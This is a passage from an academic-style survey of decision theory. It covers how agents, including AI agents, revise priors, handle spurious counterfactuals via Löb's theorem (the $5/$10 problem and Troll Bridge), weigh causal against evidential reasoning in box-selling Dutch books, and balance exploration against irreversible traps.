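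Pettigrew adds that even the strict arguments depend on a person's prior still having authority for her. If evidence permits several priors, hers has authority only because it is the one through which she sees the world, and a new idea can make her step back from it. This typically happens when she realizes that she would have started with different credences if she had thought of the idea earlier. The change is usually local, so a new category of politician may unsettle her views about Jan but not her estimate of the number of white rhinos. On Pettigrew's account, no norm determines when a prior should lose its authority.

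Someone who accepts the uniqueness thesis avoids this difficulty, because the evidence would fix the right credences for the enlarged set of options regardless of the old credences. But this requires a unique prior, and nobody has managed to specify one.

### Leaving room for "something else"

One way to keep conditioning is to give every reasoner a catch-all, a statement meaning "something I have not thought of". In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends this approach. Suppose someone with a wrapped book gives credence 0.5 to its being a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to something else. When short stories occur to her, she might split the 0.2 into 0.15 for stories and 0.05 for anything still missing, and leave her credences in novels and poems unchanged. On this view, all awareness growth is refinement, which means learning to distinguish possibilities one had lumped together.

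Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a statement whose content they can't describe. de Canson answers that one can still know a good deal about such a statement. If a wrapped book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to expect that the right one is still unformulated. Familiar options can be just as hard to assign probabilities to, for instance if the friend has never mentioned novels or poems.

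Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can have beliefs about a catch-all but doubt that rationality requires it. De Canson replies that coherence already requires it, because anyone with a credence in "it is a novel or poems" must also have one in its negation, which is the catch-all.

This defense shows how a coherent reasoner can make room for a new idea, but it doesn't determine how she should divide the 0.2 or whether her other credences should change, which de Canson treats as separate questions. The defense also assumes that she knows her options are incomplete. Someone convinced that every book must be a novel or poems has no catch-all to split. De Canson classes this as a failure of logical omniscience, which orthodox Bayesians have to deal with anyway. Such failures are normal for a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics, so a catch-all helps least when logical uncertainty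 is greatest.

### Committing before an idea occurs

An overlooked possibility can do more damage to an updateless agent, because the agent may commit to a policy before thinking of everything relevant. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that advanced AI systems will do this, since an agent that stops to think may lose a race to commit. They examine the problem using a version of Chicken in which one driver, Alice, faces an opponent who perfectly predicts her policy.

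The predictor moves first. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal predictor dares if he foresees that she would then swerve, and swerves if he foresees that she would dare regardless. Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she commits to always daring and expects to get 0.

Then the predictor dares. This gives Alice the new idea that he may be "crazy", meaning he dares whatever he foresees. An updateful agent would now swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. A closed-minded updateless agent would ignore the new idea and crash. An open-minded updateless agent asks what probability p she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and which policy would have been best under that prior.

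If she always dares, she loses 10 against a crazy predictor and nothing against a normal one, so her expected payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, her expected payoff is −1, because a normal predictor foresees this and dares, just as a crazy one does. She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10. She abandons her commitment to daring at p = 0.2, where its expected payoff is −2, but keeps it at p = 0.05, where its expected payoff is −0.5.

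In the second case she will crash. A normal predictor would have swerved, foreseeing that she would dare, so this one must be crazy. She dares anyway because she is still updateless in that she doesn't condition on what she has seen. Her observation affects her choice only by giving her an idea that changes the prior.

Open-mindedness can also let a normal predictor exploit Alice. If her revised prior puts p above 1/10, he can foresee that his daring will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. He therefore dares, and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that revises its policy except when doing so would let others exploit it in this way. At p = 0.2, that agent keeps daring, with an expected value of −2 by its own revised prior. They show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid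 such exploitation, and they prefer to accept the exploitation.

Their preference is reasonable if Alice trusts her revised prior. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. But an opponent may gain by deliberately behaving strangely to give her new ideas. She can protect herself by soundly judging how likely each idea was at the outset, but the theory takes that judgment as given.

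The principle of indifference, which Macé and colleagues mention as an unrealistic example, would set p at 1/2, so Alice would swerve. If she divided normal predictors into ten personality types and treated those ten and the other kind of opponent as equally likely, p would be 1/11 and she would dare. A more realistic approach would be to consider what evolutionary process might have produced her opponent. Someone still has to decide which approach gives the prior she should have had.

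### Revising a prior by reflection

Alice could also change her prior without thinking of any new kind of predictor. She might start with p at 1/2 by the principle of indifference, then decide that this is a poor principle and lower p to 0.05 after considering how such opponents evolve. Macé and colleagues think agents should plausibly be able to reopen commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors. They want to extend their theory to cover this, especially for logical priors, but they are not sure that any good principles for those exist.

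Changing one's mind without new evidence reduces accuracy. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4 in the morning and 0.8 in the evening, though she has learned nothing in between. Under the squared penalty, her two credences receive a total penalty of 0.40 if it rains and 0.80 if it doesn't. If she had stayed at 0.6 all day, the total would have been 0.32 or 0.72, which is lower in both cases.

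Pettigrew replies that by the evening she can no longer choose her morning credence. Staying at 0.4 would be better if it stays dry but worse if it rains, so she is permitted to change her credence. An updateless agent can't dismiss the comparison as easily, because it is supposed to follow the policy that looks best from its original prior. It would have to say that it now has a better idea of which prior it should have started with.

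An agent that expects to reflect may also try to prevent itself from doing so. According to Macé and colleagues, an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only if staying open-minded required too much computation, might leave it with beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or led other agents to treat it differently. For example, a rival may find a fixed policy easier to simulate and so take it more seriously as a commitment. This again gives the agent a reason to commit early, and the agent has to judge how strong that reason is using the prior it hasn't yet improved.

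### Not knowing one's own prior

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives another reason to revise a prior. Demski's imagined AI builders have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates and want the AI to find out which is right. Suppose candidate A assigns some danger a probability of one in a million, and candidate B assigns it one in ten. Precautions reduce utility by 10 but save 1,000 if the danger is real, so they are worth taking under B but not under A. An even mixture assigns the danger a probability of about 0.05, which gives precautions a net expected value of about 40. An AI that kept to this mixture would go on taking precautions even after establishing that its builders' prior was A. With larger stakes, this could be disastrous by A's standards.

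Demski then applies the argument to people. Nobody can write down their own prior in full, so a person who wants to be updateless is in the same position as the AI. If the AI should keep learning which prior to use, so should the person. This seems right, at least in that committing forever to a first guess at one's own prior would be unwise by one's own standards.

Demski imagines a critic who objects that an agent has to trust its own prior, because by its own calculations no other beliefs would serve it better. He answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can specify in complete detail. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs. The critic replies that Alice can condition on those beliefs when she discovers them, so she needs no new prior. Demski responds that she would need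 a credence for every form those beliefs might take, and her mind may be too small to hold all the possible states of a mind as large as itself.

That is a good reason for an agent with limited computing power to adopt better beliefs directly. But Alice still uses her own beliefs to decide whose beliefs are better.

Demski goes further and says that people are trying to find "the correct" prior, not just "our" prior. He calls this standard "subjectively objective" and compares it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of ethics, in which human values determine what is right but people can still be mistaken about it. Similarly, a person's deepest standards might determine which prior is correct for her, even if she currently believes a different one is.

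The two-candidate argument supports a standard of this kind, but not a single correct prior for everyone. The builders' mistake would be a disaster by candidate A, while failing to take precautions would be a disaster by candidate B. Builders whose prior was B could use the same argument to have their AI discard A. In each case, the AI discovers a fact about its builders that doesn't show the other group is wrong. To show that an endorsed prior is uniquely correct, Demski would have to show that all reasoners would endorse the same prior after enough reflection. He doesn't argue for this, and if Pettigrew is right that several priors can be rational, careful reasoners may end up with different ones.

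In a footnote, Demski suggests a test that depends less on who applies it. He regards a coin toss as fair if he can naturally see it as part of a series of tosses in which heads come up about half the time, with no other pattern he can exploit. Two people with similar abilities would usually agree about this even if they want different things, much as logical inductors come to agree on a price of 10 cents for unpredictable digits of pi. This gives some support to the 50-50 prior in counterfactual mugging. It gives much less support to any particular prior for a danger that can happen only once, because such an event belongs to many different series and someone has to choose which one is natural.

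## What could make a belief about an untaken action correct

Someone who doubts her prior for a series of coin tosses can watch more tosses. A belief about an action she did not take is harder to check, because nobody will ever observe the result.

Suppose she guesses heads and the coin lands tails. How would it have landed if she had guessed tails? The natural answer is tails, since a guess doesn't affect a coin. This answer changes the guess and holds the coin fixed. But she could also describe what happened by her guess and whether it differed from the coin, written "guess XOR coin". If she changes her guess to tails and holds fixed that the two differed, the coin must have landed heads.

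The second answer is silly, but the probabilities don't rule it out. If each of the four combinations of guess and coin has a probability of 1/4 before the toss, then so does each of the four combinations of guess and "guess XOR coin". The probabilities are the same under either description, so a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination, doesn't determine what to hold fixed. People reject the second answer because they know that a guess doesn't affect how a coin lands.

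Nobody has comparable knowledge about mathematics. If the guess is whether a remote digit of pi is even, a logical inductor's prices give only a joint distribution over the sentences involved. Which sentence is simpler, and so might seem natural to hold fixed, depends on the language. In a language where X is a basic word meaning "guess XOR digit", the digit is the more complicated quantity because it has to be written as "guess XOR X".

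### Choosing $5 over $10

An agent that reasons by proof can also mislead itself about what an action would do. Imagine an idealized program that can determine whether PA proves any given sentence, including sentences about the program itself. It has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It goes through a list of claims that each assign a payoff to both choices, and acts on the first one PA proves. Suppose the first claim, S, is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing".

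The program will take the $5 bill. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P.

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. Then the program takes the $5 bill, because $5 is more than nothing.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10 bill, so the second half is true as well, since logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.
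4. Therefore, if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves S, then S".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, and the program takes the $5 bill.

Decision theorists call the second half of S a spurious counterfactual. The program can prove it only because it will not take the $10 bill. The claim is true in the logician's sense of "if" but useless for choosing an action, and the program never receives evidence that contradicts it.

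Careful design can prevent such proofs. The program that Soares and Fallenstein describe looks for the best outcome first, so it would begin by searching for a proof that some action yields $10. If PA could prove that the program won't take the $10 bill, PA would also prove that taking it yields $10, because anything follows from a false condition. The program would then take the bill, contradicting the first proof. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that the program won't take the $10 bill. But this protects the program only when it reasons about its own choice. If it assesses another program that always takes the $5 bill, it can still prove any claim about what would happen if that program took the $10 bill.

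Another safeguard is the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take. The proof of S then fails at the second step, because PA can't rule out that the agent will take the $10 bill.

### An objective structure

Blocking bad proofs does not explain what makes a counterfactual belief correct. One answer is that correct beliefs match an objective causal or logical structure in the world. For the coin, this structure comes from physics. For two identical programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Soares and Fallenstein sketch a graph with arrows from the shared program to each player's move, so changing the program's output changes both moves.

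This is easy to draw for exact copies. But suppose the opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. If an arrow runs from the agent's program to the opponent's move, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. Without the arrow, the agent treats the opponent's move as fixed and defects. Soares and Fallenstein had no rule for when to draw the arrow, such as when the opponent runs the agent's program in another programming language or bases its move on a rough model of the agent. They thought there might be no satisfactory general method.

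Even people who agree on a causal graph can disagree about what to hold fixed. Suppose a witness blurts out that the accused took part in a gang fight, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if he hadn't. A juror might cut the links leading into the fight and set it to "did not happen", but keep her memory of the testimony. She then needs another explanation for the testimony, such as a conspiracy against the accused, which would also suggest that he is innocent. The judge surely meant her to set aside the testimony as well, but nothing in the graph requires this.

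One could try to define a structure for mathematics by starting Demski's 2012 procedure from a false supposition and letting it draw only true sentences. The supposition might be consistent with either of two true sentences, B and C, but not with both. Whichever is drawn first then excludes the other, so their probabilities under the supposition depend on the language, as Demski's prior does.

Philosophers disagree about whether impossible suppositions have any such structure. On David Lewis's influential account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so Lewis counts the sentence as trivially true whatever C is. Timothy Williamson defends this result. Opponents reply that "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have been famous" seems true, while "if Hobbes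 had squared the circle, he would have been a fish" seems false. Many of them add impossible worlds to Lewis's account and rank those by similarity too.

If Williamson is right, then when a program defects, it is true that cooperating would have brought it 2, but equally true that cooperating would have brought it 0, or any other amount. Such claims therefore can't guide the program's choice. Even if his opponents are right, they still need an account of which impossible worlds are most similar to ours.

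### Explaining counterfactuals with counterfactuals

It may also be impossible to justify a rule for counterfactuals without relying on counterfactuals. The obvious defense of a rule, that agents who used it would do better than agents who didn't, is itself a counterfactual claim, and it compares the agents only in situations that one already regards as possible. Some LessWrong contributors conclude that any explanation of counterfactuals must be circular in this way.

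This need not be fatal, since people also have to take some truths for granted before they can test others. But it makes uniqueness harder to show, because more than one rule may pass its own test. In Newcomb's problem, the earlier example of an open box with $1,000 and a closed box that may hold $1 million, causal and evidential reasoning both pass their own tests. By causal reasoning, taking both boxes is always $1,000 better than taking only the closed one. By evidential reasoning, taking only the closed box is far better, because a good predictor will probably have filled it in that case.

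### Many permissible counterfactuals

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes a subjective theory that he learned from Sam Eisenstat. He compares it to probability theory, whose axioms mathematicians could work out without first deciding which prior was correct. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals might allow many different beliefs about untaken actions and require only that they satisfy a few constraints.

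C(A|B) means "A would be true if B were". It is hard to deny that if C(A|B) holds and B is true, then A must be true. For example, an agent might believe that it would find $10 if it opened a drawer. If it opens the drawer and finds $3, it has to give up that belief. An agent can therefore test what it believes about an action by taking it.

But the constraint has no effect on actions that the agent never takes. A program that always takes the $5 bill can keep believing that taking the $10 bill would have earned it nothing. The constraint doesn't settle the question about the coin either. Whether the guesser holds fixed the coin or "guess XOR coin", the result for her actual guess is the actual result, so both answers satisfy the constraint.

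Demski calls a theory with almost no further constraints "permissive CDT". Its counterfactuals need not follow physical causes. The theory allows, but does not require, an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Supposing an action as if learning it

On the inferential theory, supposing an action is the same as learning that one takes it. A Bayesian does this by conditioning on the action, while an agent that reasons by proof adds "I take this action" to its axioms and works out what follows. EDT is based on this idea, which doesn't require a separate causal structure.

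The theory's answers about the coin depend on what the guesser knows. If she has seen the coin land tails and is still deciding what to guess, supposing that she guesses tails leaves the coin at tails. If a reliable predictor has told her only that her guess will be wrong, supposing that she guesses tails implies that the coin landed heads. A defender of EDT will find this reasonable, since she would expect heads if she learned that she was going to guess tails. A defender of CDT will reply that her guess has no effect on the coin.

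### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

One way to settle this dispute would be to show that one side loses money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer can take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

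Any box he buys contains money only if her prediction was wrong, so it is worth $0.75 on average (0.25 × $3), and he loses an average of $0.25. An EDT buyer sees this and buys nothing.

A CDT buyer reasons that his choice can't change what is already in the boxes. At least one box contains $3, because the seller can't have predicted that he would buy both. The two boxes' probabilities of containing money therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of the probabilities is 1/2 or more. He calculates that this box is worth at least $1.50 and buys it. After paying, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

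Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. The CDT buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and he predicts his Tuesday choice as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box and lose an average of $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He loses money for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

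This conflicts with a principle that defenders of CDT might be expected to accept. The simplest case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that one should not choose an act one knows to be worse than some particular alternative. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument that the reasons for this principle also support applying it to sequences of choices. A buyer who pays on Monday knows that refusing twice would have left him $0.20 better off.

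### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer still values one of them at $1.05 or more, but it is worth only about $0.95. A defender could object that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. If he chose a box by tossing a coin, the seller would be right only half the time, and with $3 in the boxes he would make an average profit of $0.50. But Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a seller who can see whether he is tossing a coin and who empties both boxes if he does. And if the buyer is a deterministic program whose code she has read, she can always predict its choice.

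Another reply appeals to risk aversion. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have a similar case, in which CDT recommends a gamble although a safe option seems more rational. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) answers that CDT recommends the gamble only to risk-neutral agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume a risk-neutral buyer, so a risk-averse one might turn down the boxes. But a more accurate seller, who was right 99% of the time, could make the boxes look very attractive by putting $90 in each one she expected the buyer not to buy. He would think he had at least an even chance of winning $90 for $1, but he would lose $0.10 on average.

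Defenders of CDT can also deny that losing money shows irrationality. Wolfgang Schwarz, criticizing a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers it rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million. On this view, the situation rewards irrational people. This defense is better in Newcomb's problem than against the seller, because taking both boxes leaves nobody poorer, while the CDT buyer pays for a losing bet when he could have walked away.

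A CDT buyer could avoid the loss by using imprecise credences. He could consider two probability distributions, one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each purchase by its lower expected value. He would then buy neither box, but he could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking both is $1,000 better under every distribution. Elga's objection to refusing a pair of bets doesn't apply here, because the buyer can't buy both boxes.

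Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their example as devastating for CDT in its usual form, and it seems to show that the buyer needs some other way to choose. The example is less useful for working out what he should believe about the box he didn't take.

### Demski's Dutch book

Demski argues more generally that an agent is open to a Dutch book whenever its counterfactual and conditional expectations for an action differ.

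Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor provides an example. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take only the closed box or both boxes. Conditional on taking only the closed box, it expects $1 million. But if it reasons causally, it gives the closed box an even chance of being full whatever it does, so its counterfactual expectation for taking only that box is $500,000. A bookie who knows these numbers can proceed as follows:

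1. Before the agent decides, the bookie offers a contract that counts only if the agent takes just the closed box. The contract then pays one millionth of the agent's winnings above $500,000, and the agent owes one millionth of any shortfall.
2. The agent is betting on a future event, so it uses its conditional expectation. It sees an even chance of gaining $0.50, values the contract at $0.25, and buys it for $0.20.
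3. As the agent decides, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for $0.10.
4. The agent now uses counterfactual expectations. If it took only the closed box, it would expect $500,000, and the contract would be worth nothing on average. If it took both boxes, the contract would be void. It therefore sells the contract back whichever action it prefers, and has lost $0.10.

The argument assumes that the agent gives the action nonzero probability. An agent that was certain it would take both boxes would pay nothing for the contract. A CDT defender can therefore accept that the two expectations must agree about the action an agent knows it will take, but deny that they must agree about other actions. Demski replies that real agents seldom know exactly what they will do, and that a decision theory should give good advice to agents that are uncertain.

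The source of the uncertainty matters too. Suppose the agent will take only the closed box if and only if its hand slips, so the contract pays only after a slip. If the agent can still keep the contract after a slip, selling it after acting as intended does not guarantee a loss, because the contract was a fair bet on slipping.

The argument also assumes that buying the contract doesn't change how likely each action is, and that the agent doesn't plan ahead. An agent that foresaw the second offer would know that it would buy the contract for $0.20 and then sell it for $0.10, so it would decline the first offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer noticed that a buyer could avoid a similar trap this way, so they put their extra choice before the sale of the boxes instead of after it. Demski could reply that a rational agent shouldn't have to refuse a bet that looks favorable just because it knows it will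 soon value the bet differently without having learned anything.

It is also unclear whether every Dutch book reveals incoherent beliefs. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani, 2015) proposes that an agent is incoherent only if it would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. By this test, the Dutch book arguments for the axioms of probability succeed, but a well-known argument for trusting one's own future credences fails. A CDT defender could try to show that Demski's argument fails too, since it works only if some of the claims are about the agent's own actions.

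Even if Demski is right, his argument requires only that an agent's two expectations match. It doesn't determine what they should be, so an agent whose expectations were equally mistaken would meet this requirement.

### Troll Bridge

If the two expectations have to agree, the simplest policy is to adopt the inferential theory and use conditional expectations for everything. Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it doesn't cross. If it crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

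The agent follows EDT and is certain of everything that PA proves. It also uses a version of the chicken rule: it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. This ensures that a consistent agent never has to condition on an action it has ruled out. The troll considers this rule a bad reason to cross, and blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

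1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. The agent is then certain of B, so it expects −10 conditional on crossing, which is worse than the 0 it gets for staying.
3. If it crosses anyway, it can't be because crossing looked better. It must have given crossing a probability of zero and followed the chicken rule.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves B, then B".
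6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B. The agent is certain that crossing would bring −10, and it stays.

The post *pitfalls with proofs* gives a plainer version about an agent called Rob. If Rob crossed after proving that crossing would blow up the bridge, he would be inconsistent, and the troll punishes inconsistency. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

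The agent's prior makes no difference. An agent with a 1% credence that the troll would find its reason bad ought to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. But this agent is certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, and would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. Demski considers this the real problem. The agent's caution would be understandable if it refused to cross because it thought PA was probably inconsistent.

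The agent's only reason for thinking that crossing is bad is that it would have to be malfunctioning to do something it thinks is bad. Some readers find this reasoning sane, and an observer who knows the agent's program and sees it start to cross should indeed expect an explosion. But the agent is still deciding whether to cross. A chess player who reasoned this way might see that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in four moves, yet reject it on the grounds that only weak players put their queens in danger, so she would bungle the next three moves.

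Limiting an agent's proof search doesn't guarantee that it avoids the problem Löb's theorem raises. Others object that real agents can search only a limited number of proofs, while the theorem concerns everything that PA can prove. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources.

### Where the theories part ways

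Every step of the proof is valid under the inferential theory. If supposing an action is the same as learning of it, an agent certain of B must expect −10 when it supposes that it crosses.

The third step fails under the subjective theory. The agent decides by counterfactual expectation, which doesn't have to follow from what PA proves. Even if PA proved B, the agent could believe that it would get 10 if it crossed. It might then cross because crossing looked better, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. PA therefore can't prove that if B is provable, B is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The agent also doesn't need the chicken rule, because it can hold a counterfactual belief about an action it gives probability zero.

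Objective theories can block the same step, but only if they have the right structure. An agent's decision to cross can't physically cause its logic to be inconsistent. A theory that includes logical links also needs a reason why no link runs from crossing to inconsistency, even though PA proves that crossing implies inconsistency. Eisenstat originally presented Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT. Demski resisted the argument for a long time because he couldn't see what "logical causality" would be. He stopped resisting when he realized that Eisenstat's subjective theory didn't need an answer.

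An agent could also avoid the problem by not becoming fully certain of what it proves. Demski finds this unprincipled. An agent that ignores a proof loses some money to anyone who bets on the proven statement, which is a general reason to accept proofs, and he knows of no general reason to make an exception for this problem.

### Agreement in fact but not under supposition

Demski's Dutch book argument counts against letting counterfactual expectations differ from conditional ones, but Troll Bridge is a reason not to calculate counterfactual expectations from conditional ones. He proposes that the two should agree in fact but may differ under a supposition.

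Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The bookie can't exploit the agent, because the two expectations don't differ. Now suppose, as in the first step of the proof, that PA proves B. The conditional expectation for crossing then falls to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can remain at 10. The agent would then cross for a good reason and get 10, so the proof fails. Since PA doesn't prove B, the two expectations differ only in a situation that doesn't arise.

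The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses because of a difference between its two expectations. Demski replies that this troll would punish agents simply for departing from EDT. Since EDT agents don't cross either, nobody could cross safely, and staying would no longer be a mistake.

The weakness is that the agent's expectations just happen to agree. Demski wanted further constraints that would make them converge as the agent learns, without forcing them to match at all times. He had not yet built a theory with such constraints, but he thought this approach had a good chance of basically solving the problem of counterfactuals.

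Making the two expectations agree also helps little if the conditional expectation is a poor guide. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which would take the better action only after a cosmic ray hit it, could make its expectations agree by believing that this action would cause damage, but that belief would be mistaken. If the agent refuses to adopt it, Demski's bookie can win almost nothing from it. If it gives a cosmic ray a probability of one in a billion, and its two expectations differ by $1,000, it will pay at most a ten-thousandth of a cent for his contract. The betting argument is therefore weakest for actions the agent hardly ever takes, which are also the actions it has had the least chance to learn about.

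## What a method for learning counterfactuals has to get right

An agent learns little about an action it rarely takes, because after each decision it sees only the result of the action it took. Computer scientists study this as the bandit problem, in which a gambler at a slot machine with several arms pulls one per round and sees what it pays. If each arm's odds stay the same, she can pull each one many times and compare the averages. Most of this research assumes that the arms she didn't pull also had definite payoffs in that round. In a Newcomblike problem, the payoffs depend on a prediction of her choice, so it is less clear what the other arms would have paid.

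A method should at least predict accurately what follows from the actions the agent takes, which even permissive CDT requires. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a simple way to build this into a logical inductor. Each trader predicts what would follow from every action open to the agent, and the market scores the trader only on its prediction for the action the agent takes. Suppose the agent always takes a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill because a rich trader predicts that taking the $10 bill would bring nothing. The market never scores that prediction, so the trader keeps its money and the agent keeps taking the $5 bill. Benson-Tilsen offered the scheme as a baseline and thought it probably suffered from spurious counterfactuals of this kind.

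### Two hypotheses about the boxes

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a repeated version of Newcomb's problem in which even an informative result may teach the agent nothing. A small box always holds $1. A large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent uses a market that sets a price for what each action would pay. The only constraint on these prices is that the price for the action the agent takes has to match its actual payoff.

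On the physical hypothesis, the agent's choice does not affect what is already in the boxes. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the large box holds 10p dollars on average, so one-boxing would pay 10p dollars and two-boxing 10p + 1 dollars. On the logical hypothesis, the prediction varies with the choice, so one-boxing would pay $10 and two-boxing $1.

| Probability of one-boxing | Physical hypothesis: one box | Physical hypothesis: two boxes | Logical hypothesis: one box | Logical hypothesis: two boxes |
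|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| 1/2 | $5 | $6 | $10 | $1 |
| 1 | $10 | $11 | $10 | $1 |

An agent that believes the physical hypothesis normally takes both boxes, since it always expects to get $1 more that way. If it is certain to do so, both hypotheses correctly predict that it will get $1. They differ only in what they predict for one-boxing, which the agent never tries.

Now suppose the agent sees some value in experimenting, and the market gives each choice even odds. The hypotheses then differ by $5 about the payoff of each action. The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the logical hypothesis predicted, while the physical hypothesis predicted $5. The physical hypothesis survives this apparent refutation because p becomes 1 once the market updates on the agent's choice, and the hypothesis then gives $10 for one-boxing and $11 for two-boxing. The agent concludes that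 it would have got $11 by taking both boxes, and no later observation can refute this.

A trader that believes the logical hypothesis can't make money by correcting the market. Suppose it buys a claim on the payoff of one-boxing for $5 and sells a claim on the payoff of two-boxing for $6. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains $5 because the claim it bought rises to $10, but loses $5 because the claim it sold rises to $11. If the agent takes both boxes, the trader gains $5 because the claim it sold falls to $1, but loses $5 because the claim it bought falls to zero. Demski suspected that no trader could profit from the logical hypothesis here, but left the question open.

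If he is right, the agent may keep taking $1 a round when it could have $10, even though its beliefs about the actions it takes are accurate. A good method must therefore also correct errors about the actions it doesn't take.

Eisenstat once defended the agent's beliefs by arguing that the agent might think the predictor pays $10 for one-boxing only when the agent does it as an experiment, and nothing when it does it for the money. An agent with this belief one-boxes only to experiment, so it never tests the belief. Demski agreed that such an agent could not learn, but he did not think this justified a learning rule that always protects the physical hypothesis. An agent should be able to find out that a $10 bill is worth more than a $5 bill simply by trying them.

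### Bets that return the stake

The trader in this example fails to profit because both of its bets stay open whatever the agent does. The market cancels a conditional bet and returns the stake if the agent doesn't take the action the bet is about. With conditional bets, the trader gains $5 on whichever action the agent takes and gets its stake on the other back. Its wealth therefore grows until the prices approach $10 and $1, and the agent then takes one box.

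The usual conditional bet brings back the Troll Bridge problem. To bet on A given B at a price of 40 cents, a trader can buy a share in "A and B" together with 0.4 of a share in not-B. This pays $1 if A and B are both true, returns the 40 cents if B is false, and pays nothing if B is true and A is false. The bet is made of ordinary shares, so its price responds to proofs. A proof that B rules out A makes the share in "A and B" worthless, even if A has been true every time B was. A proof that crossing the bridge is bad would therefore lower the price of a bet on crossing safely.

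Demski wants a conditional bet that is basic in the market instead of built from other shares. Its price could then stay high despite the proof if the agent had always crossed safely. He thought someone had once worked out something similar for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it, and it had probably responded to proofs too. The idea also has the philosophical drawback that Demski would have to reject the ratio formula even when it is defined, while philosophers who follow Popper and Rényi in taking conditional probability as basic generally still accept it in those cases.

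Conditional bets also don't help with an action that the agent never takes. The market refunds all bets conditional on that action, so nobody loses money on an absurd price. The method therefore needs some way to make the agent try the action.

### Experiments, traps and trolls

One solution is to force the agent to act at random now and then. This guarantees that it tries everything, including a button that destroys the world. If it presses the button with a probability of 1% each day, the chance that it avoids the button for 1,000 days is about 1 in 23,000. Exploring less over time may only delay the disaster. If the probability is 1/(n + 1) on day n, the chance of avoiding the button through day n is also 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero. If the probability shrinks much faster, the agent might survive, but it might also try harmless actions too few times to learn about them.

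Demski prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. Suppose it has 100 choices left and a familiar action yields a reward of 1 each time. An untried button either yields 1.25 each time or is a trap that reduces all rewards to zero forever. If the agent assigns the trap probability q, its expected total reward is 125(1 − q) if it presses the button and 100 if it doesn't, so it presses the button if q is below 0.2.

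An agent with q at 0.1 will press the button, and an agent with q at 0.3 won't. The first loses everything if the button is a trap, while the second gives up 25 if it is safe and never learns that it was. Neither can improve its estimate through experience before it has to choose. Weighing the value of information is better than pressing every button, but it protects an agent only if the agent's prior is good enough for it to recognize traps.

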